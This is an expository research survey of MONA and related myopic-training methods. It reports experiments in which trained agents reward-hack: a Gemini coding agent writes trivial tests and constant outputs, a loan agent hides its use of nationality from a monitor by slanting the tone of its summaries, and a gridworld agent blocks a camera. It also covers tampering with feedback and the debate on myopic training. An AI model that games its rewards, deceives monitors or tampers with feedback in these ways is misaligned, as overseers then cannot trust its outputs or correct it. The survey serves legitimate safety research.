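| Why note B works | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Total for A | Total for B | MONA favours |
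|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats figures the answerer tends to misread, and the overseer sees this | 50% | 90% | 1.4 | 1.7 | B |
| It exploits a flaw in the grading that the overseer has not noticed | 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.3 | A |

Ordinary training with full weight on the outcome favours B in both rows. In the second row, MONA avoids the hack even though the overseer never detects it. MONA would also avoid a good strategy that the overseer failed to understand.

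The approval serves the same purpose as Dietterich's pseudo-rewards, which stood in for whatever came after a subtask. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the MONA agent's behaviour is optimal for the whole task. They also prove that if the approval is instead based on how an expert would carry on, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every state it picks the best next action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and a measured reward that is worth maximising.

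The change to the training code is small. The program collects complete runs as usual, splits each into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if it is not already included, and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update.

### What each agent gains from controlling

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe what the cut removes. In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and some nodes represent the agent's actions while others represent the rewards it maximises. An agent has a control incentive on a node if a path runs from one of its actions through that node to one of those rewards.

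Theorem 3.1 compares the two agents when they take action aₜ. Write sₜ for the state that this action produces, and T for the last step:

- The ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from sₜ to s_T and every reward from rₜ to r_T.
- The MONA agent has a control incentive on sₜ, rᴵₜ and rᴬₜ, and on no later state or reward.

The proof follows the arrows from actions to rewards. For the ordinary agent, a path runs from the action through sₜ, sₜ₊₁ and so on to each later reward. The MONA agent's actions affect later states through the same arrows, but aₜ is not trained to maximise the later rewards, so no path through a later state ends in a reward in its objective.

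The MONA agent is rewarded for the overseer's approval, so it has an incentive to make the overseer think well of an action, for example by describing it misleadingly. It has no incentive to set things up now so that it can mislead the overseer later.

The idea of removing an incentive by cutting causal paths comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their agent maximises only the share of its effect on the reward that does not pass through the delicate part.

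In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can shove the person into the river. An ordinary agent shoves the person and takes the short way, earning 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person would still be on the path after a shove. By that calculation, shoving gains it nothing, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way.

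Removing the incentive does not guarantee a good result. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' experiments and treated the users' interests as delicate. The interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because even random recommendations change what users like in that simulation. They also found that context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

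MONA is less selective than a path-specific objective, which requires designers to name the delicate part and estimate how it would have developed without the agent's influence. MONA cuts every path that runs through a later step, so nobody has to know in advance what the agent might misuse. This also cuts the useful paths, and the approval restores only those that an overseer can recognise.

### Tests that are easy to pass

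In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should give. The same model then writes the program, given the problem and its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues chose this task to represent work in which people depend on an AI to help define what counts as success.

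A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests from 0 to 1, checking that each one uses a valid input and expects the right output. It does not check whether the tests cover the problem. The program's score is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program score.

These scores reward trivial tests under ordinary training. Ignoring length, suppose the model writes ten correct and thorough tests and a program that passes seven. Its total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. If it instead writes ten correct but trivial tests and a program that passes them all, its total is 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. The test writer's score is the same in both cases because a correct test gets full marks even if it is trivial. Even if trivial tests scored zero, the total would be 1.0, which is still higher than 0.8.

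The training results matched this arithmetic. At the start, the model made obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent wrote better programs, but the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, nine of its ten test inputs were single words and the other was empty, while the MONA agent also included whole sentences and single letters.

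After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function, which solves the problem but takes a few more characters. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

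Farquhar and colleagues ran each version ten times and also scored the programs on high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training. The ordinary agent earned more reward during training but did worse on these tests, so a developer who looked only at training reward would have picked the worse agent.

The MONA agent wrote better tests even though its test score did not reward coverage either, probably because nothing trained it to make its tests narrower. The same weights wrote the tests and the programs, so rewards for the programs could still have changed the test-writing indirectly, as in the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues found between token positions. The hack did not return in this task, though. Farquhar and colleagues checked that the MONA agent had tried multi-step hacks during training, so it did not avoid them merely because it never came across them.

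Gemini models had already trained extensively on similar problems, which left little to improve, so Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, the ordinary agent still learned the hack and the MONA agent still did not, but the MONA agent also learned nothing new. The evidence that ordinary training teaches the hack is therefore stronger than the evidence that MONA improves a model, because the latter comes from a model recovering an ability that its prompt had suppressed. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that the prompt affected what the model tried during training in ways that are hard to trace.

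### Loan decisions that should have ignored nationality

In the second task, the model first summarises an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. The summary is supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. A monitor (a fixed Gemini model) reads the summary and subtracts up to 1 point if it mentions or alludes to nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, reversed 30% of the answers at random, and then gave every accepted applicant one nationality and every rejected applicant another. Decisions based on income and expenses are therefore right 70% of the time, while those based on nationality are always right. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality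 is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, while the MONA agent reached about 0.4 and stayed there. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both, so the ordinary agent appeared to be following the rules, judging by its summaries.

To find out whether the agents' decisions depended on nationality, Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationality on each application and kept the other details and the right answer the same. An agent that uses only income and expenses would make the same decisions, while one that uses only nationality would get every decision wrong, and its score would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, and the MONA agent's hardly changed. All five runs of each version followed this pattern.

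The monitor had little effect. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of its summaries, and its decisions still depended on nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention an applicant's nationality before this training. If so, a developer cannot prevent this kind of hidden dependence just by removing the monitor's score from the reward.

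They also checked whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and measuring how much reward was lost when that copy made the decisions. The MONA agent lost about half its reward, because its summaries were neutral and its skill lay in the decision. The ordinary agent lost little at first, which means that its early summaries steered even a model that hadn't been trained to read them. By their definition, that is closer to a single-step hack. The loss then grew to about the same size as the MONA agent's, by which point the summarizer and the decision-maker had adapted to each other and the summaries had become less useful to other models.

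The loan task also shows how much the cut can reduce accuracy. Decisions went from nearly all correct to 70% correct, and the designers wanted this only because they had ruled out nationality on grounds of fairness. If the extra information had been something legitimate that nobody had thought to approve, the cut would have lowered accuracy by the same 30 percentage points.

### A camera and two boxes

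Both language-model tasks have only two steps. For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid, usually 4×4, in which an agent can push two boxes. The designers want the agent to push one box into a hole. A camera points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. It can therefore lose no more than 0.5 from moving, so the second box is always worth the extra moves to an agent that counts the whole episode.

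In this task, the experimenters can vary how far ahead the agent looks. The agent learned by value iteration, which works backwards from the end of a plan to find the best action in every state. Running it for M backward steps gives an agent that optimizes reward over M steps. M = 1 is MONA, and M = 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewards beyond the horizon don't count at all, whereas a discount would reduce the weight of later rewards gradually.

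The approval came from a policy that solves the task as intended, with one box. With exact approval, the one-step agent already behaved as the designers wanted, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With enough noise, agents with short horizons failed to do the task, agents with medium horizons did it properly, and agents with long horizons hacked. The same pattern appeared without approval, but those agents hacked less readily than agents with very noisy approval.

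The range of safe horizons also depends on how difficult the hack is. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without hacking. Developers of real systems don't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to guess low.

Training a neural network with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, gave the same contrast. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. These figures come from the released data, which Heath (2026) checked in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* before testing learned forms of approval.

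In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The agent stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This supports their explanation that MONA works by changing what training reinforces. If it worked only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, an agent that already knew the hack would have kept using it.

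### Where the protection ends

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the coding task, the agent can cheat in the second step alone by writing a program that looks up each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a forum post about *MONA* that their agent did this in some cases. They discouraged it with the penalty on long programs, an ordinary patch for a hack they had noticed.

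The protection the method gives therefore depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that is too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. That may be a long stretch of work for a weak agent and a short one for a very capable agent, though nobody knows how short.

Theorem 3.1 describes what training rewards, but a trained model may still do something that training did not reward. The path that looks best to the overseer at every step might end in a hack. An agent with a short horizon might also take the first half of a hack because that half scores well by itself, and then need only a little foresight to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove even the simpler claim that looking further ahead always earns more reward. They give a small example in which a one-step agent earns 91,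 while a two-step agent follows a path that looks better one move further ahead and ends up with −91.

A more worrying possibility is that the model has goals of its own. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah imagine an agent that thinks about its situation and picks an action that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA does not reward this, but training might favour such an agent for other reasons. They call this a reasonable concern and trace it mainly to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. Carlsmith's gold-coin example shows the same gap between myopic training and myopic behaviour.

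The evidence for the hazard is also limited by an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, in which ordinary training did not produce the coordination they expected. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was certain to value the item more than the other in half of them. They could have earned more over the series by taking turns to win at a very low price. Some agents tried to coordinate and got higher rewards when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. Agents trained with MONA also bid up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to coordinate to problems with the learning set-up, which involved two learners and much longer episodes. The result suggests that rewarding coordination across steps is not always enough for an agent to learn it.

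### The price, and who has paid it

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent given the same scores, because only the ordinary agent is trained to maximise their sum. MONA makes sense when developers don't trust that sum to measure what they want. When the measure is exact, as in Go, preventing later scores from affecting how earlier steps are trained only loses good strategies, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found Move 37.

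For the systems of early 2025, they recommended more monitoring instead of MONA, because developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot accept even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training an agent over its whole run against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is whatever the monitor misses. Since the loan agent used a present-day model and hid its use of nationality, they also advised against full-horizon training for any system with a monitor's score in its reward, unless its developers can tolerate hidden reasoning.

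Readers of the forum post questioned whether the method would produce useful agents. One expected that if a panel of AI judges scored each action of a computer-using agent in advance, the agent would learn actions that impress the judges but accomplish nothing. One author replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu page, but it would then see the menu and approve going back, so the agent would still book the table, though somewhat inefficiently. The author would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe to the author and would prevent many silly mistakes. This argument concerns an easy task, and no experiment with a language model has tested approval over a long one.

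Another reader asked why anyone would train an agent on approval when the overseer could simply choose the actions. The reply cited the experiments, in which the MONA agents ended up better than the untrained models they started from on the measures the designers cared about. In the loan task, the overseer's approval covered only whether the summary left out nationality, and the agent learned to make good decisions from the second step's own reward. The comparison the reader proposed, with the overseer choosing every action, has not appeared.

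A third asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack, with performance close to that of standard training. The authors wanted this too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected it to be easier by then, but the core team had moved on to other work.

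Outside researchers have followed up on parts of the experiments. Heath worked only with the gridworld. *Do models say what they learn?* trains an open 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, to make loan decisions by simple criteria such as nationality or age, and tests whether its written reasoning mentions them. The behaviours it studies need no multi-step reasoning, so it does not test the cut between steps. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a Google DeepMind safety team that now concentrates more on "landing things in production". No laboratory seems to have announced that it trains a deployed model with MONA, and no one seems to have repeated the two language-model experiments in full.

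## Judging an early step by running the later ones

An overseer who approves a step in advance has to guess how useful it will be. Guessing well takes a lot of work, so developers may prefer to run the rest of the task and see what happens. For example, they could give each note to a frozen copy of the answerer, check whether the answer is right, and use the result as the note-taker's local score. The note-taker would still train only on the score for its own step. No gradient would reach it from the answerer, and no later reward would enter its return, so its training would count as myopic.

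Farquhar and colleagues tried this in their loan task, and the hidden use of nationality came back.

### A frozen reader of loan summaries

The MONA agent was trained in two versions, each with a different kind of approval. In the first, a language model rated each summary. In the second, a frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The agent's own later decision did not affect the score for its summary in either version. In the nationality-swap test, only the second version's decisions changed much.

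The second agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The agent given ordinary training did the same, sometimes subtly. In one example, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, whom the data marked for acceptance, the summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the same application described an English woman, whom the data marked for rejection, the summary warned of an extremely low margin. Late in training, this agent sometimes made a summary sound negative by pointing out that the credit history was missing, although no application included one.

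Slanting the summaries' tone by nationality raises the average score if the frozen reader follows tone often enough. A reader that goes by income and expenses averages 0.4. If the summariser writes warmly about one nationality and coldly about the other, and the reader follows the tone in a fraction f of cases, the average score is f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1, because nationality always matches the recorded answer. This exceeds 0.4 when f is above 0.7.

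Freezing the reader rules out some hacks, such as a private code between the two models that only a retrained reader would understand. But the reader can already act on a discouraging summary without further training. Its reactions also stay the same throughout training, which makes them easier for the summariser to learn. Managers in hierarchical systems had difficulty learning because their workers were only half-trained and still changing.

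Theorem 3.1 still holds here, because it doesn't rule out a MONA agent having an incentive to influence its own approval. When the approval comes from running a second model, the whole later step is part of computing that approval.

The coding task probably has the same weakness, although Farquhar and colleagues report this experiment only for loans. Suppose a frozen model wrote the program and the test writer's approval was the share of tests the program passed. Even a program written to solve the task properly would pass trivial tests more often than thorough ones, so the test writer would still get higher approval by writing trivial tests.

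### How much the approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to compute approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | What they expect |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well the task would go if the overseer finished it | Among the safest, but the agent learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how well it would go if the agent finished it | Still quite safe, and often the right choice |
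| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as success |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | Blocks hacks the overseer would hardly ever complete, but not ones the agent can nudge the overseer into |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning, except for hacks that depend on something the simulator lacks |
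| The agent finishes the real task and the result sets the approval | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The frozen loan reader belongs in the fourth row, with the model standing in for the overseer. The approval in their main experiments belongs in the second row. They argue for the rest of the ranking but did not test it, and leave a full comparison in a realistic setting to future work.

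The third row shows that replacing outcomes with forecasts doesn't always prevent hacks. Suppose the overseer of the loan task asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders might notice that the tone reveals the nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price without explaining why. The overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it. MONA protects against this only if the forecast comes from someone who would object to the hack if they recognised it.

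The lower rows of the table are tempting because the agent should earn more measured reward there, since it can learn strategies that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues note that their rule against using observed consequences excludes several published methods for generating step scores automatically.

### Scoring an action that the agent did not take

Approval can also go wrong when the agent interferes with the channel that delivers it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy that Farquhar and colleagues describe as conceptually related to the frozen reader. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor how good the other, k, would be in the current state. Training then adjusts only the probability of k.

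Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. Under ordinary approval training, the action carried out is also the action scored. Under decoupled approval, the button adds 10 to the score whenever the agent happens to press it, whichever action the supervisor is rating. If the agent currently presses it half the time, the average bonus is 5:

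| Action scored | True approval | Feedback when the agent takes that action | Average feedback, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to press the button. Decoupled training keeps the true difference of 1 in favour of working. In the policy gradient, the corrupted part of the average update is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

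where c is the amount that the tampering adds. The two factors separate because the agent drew k independently of the action that caused c. The second factor is always zero, for the same reason that rewards earned before an action average out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The program stored each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent received differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

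| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, on true rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

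Myopic training produced most of the improvement, and decoupling added to it. The agents with myopic approval tampered when their route to the apples took them past the blocks, but they did not seek out the blocks. Judging by the last row, about 6% of episodes involve accidental bumps. Each figure averages two training runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

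Decoupled approval depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the supervisor can accurately judge an action's long-term value. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, which is a much better judge than most real tasks would have. The second is that tampering shifts the scores of all possible actions by the same amount. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to like one kind of action would break this assumption.

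The loan summaries break it too. A warm summary changes the frozen reader's decision about that summary, so the error depends on the action under review. Even if the agent used one summary and submitted another for scoring, the submitted one would still score higher if it hinted at nationality. Decoupling protects the channel that delivers a judgement, but it doesn't stop the action under review from influencing the judgement itself.

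### Approval learned from examples

Nobody can specify perfect approval for most tasks, so developers would probably train a model to provide approval. Heath tested this in the gridworld with the camera and the two boxes, using exact approval, approval with random noise, approval with a deliberate error, and two learned versions.

The learned versions used two simple classifiers trained on recorded steps. One estimated the probability that a step came from a run that did the task as intended, and the other the probability that it came from a run that hacked. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In some runs, Heath also calibrated the classifiers by adjusting their estimates to match how often the predicted behaviour occurred. The runs varied in the number of training examples (512 or 2,048), the agent's horizon (one step or four) and the length of training.

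No learned-approval run went back to frequent hacking. However, the best calibrated run did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval in the released MONA data. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two. Heath acknowledges this and says the zero hacking rate may show only that the approval was too weak to teach anything.

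The design also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because training the second classifier requires already knowing which runs hacked. That is easy in a grid, where a program can check whether a box blocks the camera, but MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer hasn't recognised. Heath did not test approval based on finishing the task in a simulator, which he lists as future work. The experiments therefore cover only the safer end of the range, not the part where the loan agent failed.

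### The argument between Ngo and Shah

Researchers disputed much of this before anyone ran the experiments. In 2020 Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval work, wrote an essay against myopic training, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA experiments, replied to it.

Ngo's first objection was that myopic training is harder to supervise. A designer can train a Go program by recognising a win, but to approve individual moves they must understand why each one is good. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary training can wait and score the reply, but one using myopic training has to judge the email before the reply arrives.

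Ngo also argued that this extra work buys little safety, because any approval function M can be rewritten as an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

In Dietterich's taxi problem, suppose fetching and delivering are single actions and future rewards are not discounted. Fetching the passenger has an approval of 10, the value of the whole trip, and delivering from the pickup point has an approval of 12. The formula gives fetching a reward of 10 − 12 = −2, which is the penalty for its two moves. The best behaviour is the same whether the taxi is trained on approval or reward, and working out where each action leads is equally useful in both cases. Ngo concluded that myopic training gives no particular reason to expect short-sighted thinking.

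Shah agreed with that conclusion but still favoured myopic training, because it is less likely to lead to disaster when the training signal is slightly wrong. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one, since most simple rewards make it useful to gain power or resources. A small error in approval seldom does this, because a person would have to approve the steps of the disastrous plan. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles, which a person approving each move would not have approved.

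Ngo replied that a supervisor who can spot bad behaviour and disapprove of it can equally penalise it in a reward. The harder cases are those where the supervisor misses the bad behaviour. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph well, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A prediction detailed enough to judge the novel would contain the propaganda, and might sway the supervisor into approving the plan. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo thought it would not be detailed enough to train an agent for demanding work. Someone supervising the building of a rocket, for example, must know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

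Shah and Ngo identified their main disagreement as whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often do, using habits and rules of thumb. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo doubted that this would be enough to train agents that find new strategies.

Shah and Ngo also argued about a compromise in which the overseer watches a whole run before approving each action. Shah first proposed this to avoid the effort of prediction. Ngo objected that if the first ten actions trick the overseer into thinking the eleventh state is good, all ten will earn high approval, just as they would under ordinary training. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should judge the run before it gets that long.

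The loan experiment supports Ngo on this point. It also makes the problem look worse, because the approval never depended on the agent's own later decisions, yet scoring what a separate, frozen model did with the summary was enough to bring the hack back.

The evidence on small errors favours Shah when the errors are random. In the gridworld, heavy random noise in the approval made short-horizon agents fail at the task instead of hacking. Another participant in the 2020 discussion had suggested that independent mistakes in separate judgements are fairly harmless, whereas a mistake that spreads through many judgements is as dangerous as a wrong reward. The frozen reader made the second kind of mistake. It responded to a warm tone in the same way every time, so training could exploit that response.

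The experiment in the room with the blocks fits Ngo's prediction that a myopic agent would tamper when it could do so immediately but wouldn't seek out chances to tamper. He also doubted that agents would find ways to tamper by accident if developers took basic precautions. The experiment can't test this, because it leaves the feedback blocks lying on the floor.

Ngo's central claim, that approval good enough to train a very capable agent would bring manipulation back, remains untested. Approval in the loan task depended only on whether a summary mentioned nationality, and approval in the gridworld came from a program that had already solved the puzzle. Neither task required an overseer to predict a long, unfamiliar plan in detail. The experiments also did not address the point on which Ngo and Shah agreed, because they measured what agents did and scored, not whether a myopically trained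 model was thinking ahead.

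## Mathematical reasoning supervised by step or by final answer

Ngo doubted that a supervisor could judge one step of a long plan without predicting the rest of it. Designers can avoid part of this problem by splitting a task into questions so small that a person can check each answer without knowing the plan. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains this idea, called factored cognition, with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question, but can hand up to 100 smaller questions to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each, and get the answers back at once. If each of those copies can call on 100 more, 10,101 workers put in about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year, yet nobody works for longer than 15 minutes or needs to know the overall aim.

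*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* compares two ways for a language model to work through subquestions. In one, the model writes and answers them all in one continuous text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a new context.

### A literature assistant made of small questions

Ought used this approach to improve Elicit, its literature-review assistant. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe the procedure:

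1. Split the task into a few questions that a language model can answer.
2. Run the resulting program on papers for which the developers already have the correct answers.
3. Score the final answers.
4. Where an answer is wrong, look through the record of every call to the model and find the question that failed.
5. Improve that question, for example by splitting it further, and go back to step 2.

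One task was to say whether a clinical trial used a placebo. The first version ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to a language model. It was wrong about 14 of 48 trials, and in all 14 the ranking had missed the clearest passage. The final version asks the model the question about each paragraph and combines the answers. It also works through the groups of patients in the trial, but the record showed that this contributed almost nothing.

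| Task | Test items | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did patients keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

A plain keyword search scored 94% on the first task but only 10% on the second, so the small questions mattered most where wording varied.

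Because each part had a clear job, the developers could test the parts separately. When they replaced the paragraph-finder with perfect selections, accuracy on the question about keeping to the treatment rose from 53% to 77%, so the finder caused about half of the errors. This test might fail in a system trained end-to-end, because the answerer could have adapted to the output of one particular finder.

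The final answer still influences this procedure, because the developers always had the correct answers and judged their changes largely by the final score. Their revisions form a slow outer loop, which could in principle favour a question whose wording happens to help the next step. The risk is smaller than with the copied learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because a person usually wrote each change after finding a specific fault.

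### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. The researchers trained a language model with 70 billion parameters in two main ways. For process supervision, the model imitated the worked solutions. For outcome supervision, it saw only five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer regardless of their steps, and repeated this several times.

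The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose reasoning had at least one wrong step, according to human raters. Some versions also had a reward model, a second model that scored 96 candidate solutions at test time to help choose among them.

| Training | Reward model chooses? | Final-answer error | Trace error |
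|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | No | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | No | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Yes, trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Yes, trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Yes, trained on final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Worked solutions, then step scores | Yes, trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

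Step supervision and outcome supervision produced almost the same number of right answers, but outcome supervision needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. Solutions with right answers contained wrong steps much more often under outcome supervision (12.4% in the best case) than under step supervision (3.8%). One solution correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get six face masks a day, then stated that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total.

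The 12.4% trace error applies only to models that never trained on worked solutions. A model that started from worked solutions and then trained on final answers could have a trace error as low as 3.7% (fifth row of the table). The ratings were also noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough, while the 3.8% ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%.

The method in the last row was a form of myopic training. The model sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and continued from there, so each step was its own episode. The reward model estimated whether the steps so far were correct. As in MONA, later results did not affect a step's score.

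### How local a step score is

Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model, both of which made a prediction after every step. The step-trained model was trained on human labels marking the first major mistake in a solution. The outcome-trained model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, so every step in a solution had the same label. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time.

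Part of this would happen with any good predictor. Suppose a solution has five steps and goes wrong at the fourth:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Human step label | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

In a five-step solution whose first mistake comes at step four, a reward model that has seen only the first three steps can't predict the mistake. If most solutions that begin this way succeed, its best prediction is "right" for the first three steps and "wrong" for the last two. This matches the human labels on all five steps and the outcome labels, which are all "wrong", on two. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern at the final step, where there are no later mistakes to predict. They suspect that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer.

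An outcome-trained reward model scores each step as soon as it ends, as a local reward would, but the score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A component trained on it learns to raise that chance. The difference from a local reward hardly matters in grade-school mathematics, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. It mattered a great deal in the loan task, where the frozen reader's approval brought back the hidden use of nationality. Uesato and colleagues warned that their finding might, for this reason, not hold outside mathematics.

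Even their step-trained model was partly trained on final answers. They had only 1,560 solutions marked by people, so they started its training from the weights of the outcome-trained model.

Later methods mix the two sources more openly. *LeanPRM* (2026) contrasts labels from people with those of Math-Shepherd, which continues a solution many times from a given step and judges the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains its step judgements partly by backpropagating the error on the final outcome through them. *LeanPRM* gets its own labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so a step's label need not depend on the final answer. Outside mathematics such a checker often doesn't exist. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that for software agents the correctness of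 a single action is rarely clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, giving 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4.

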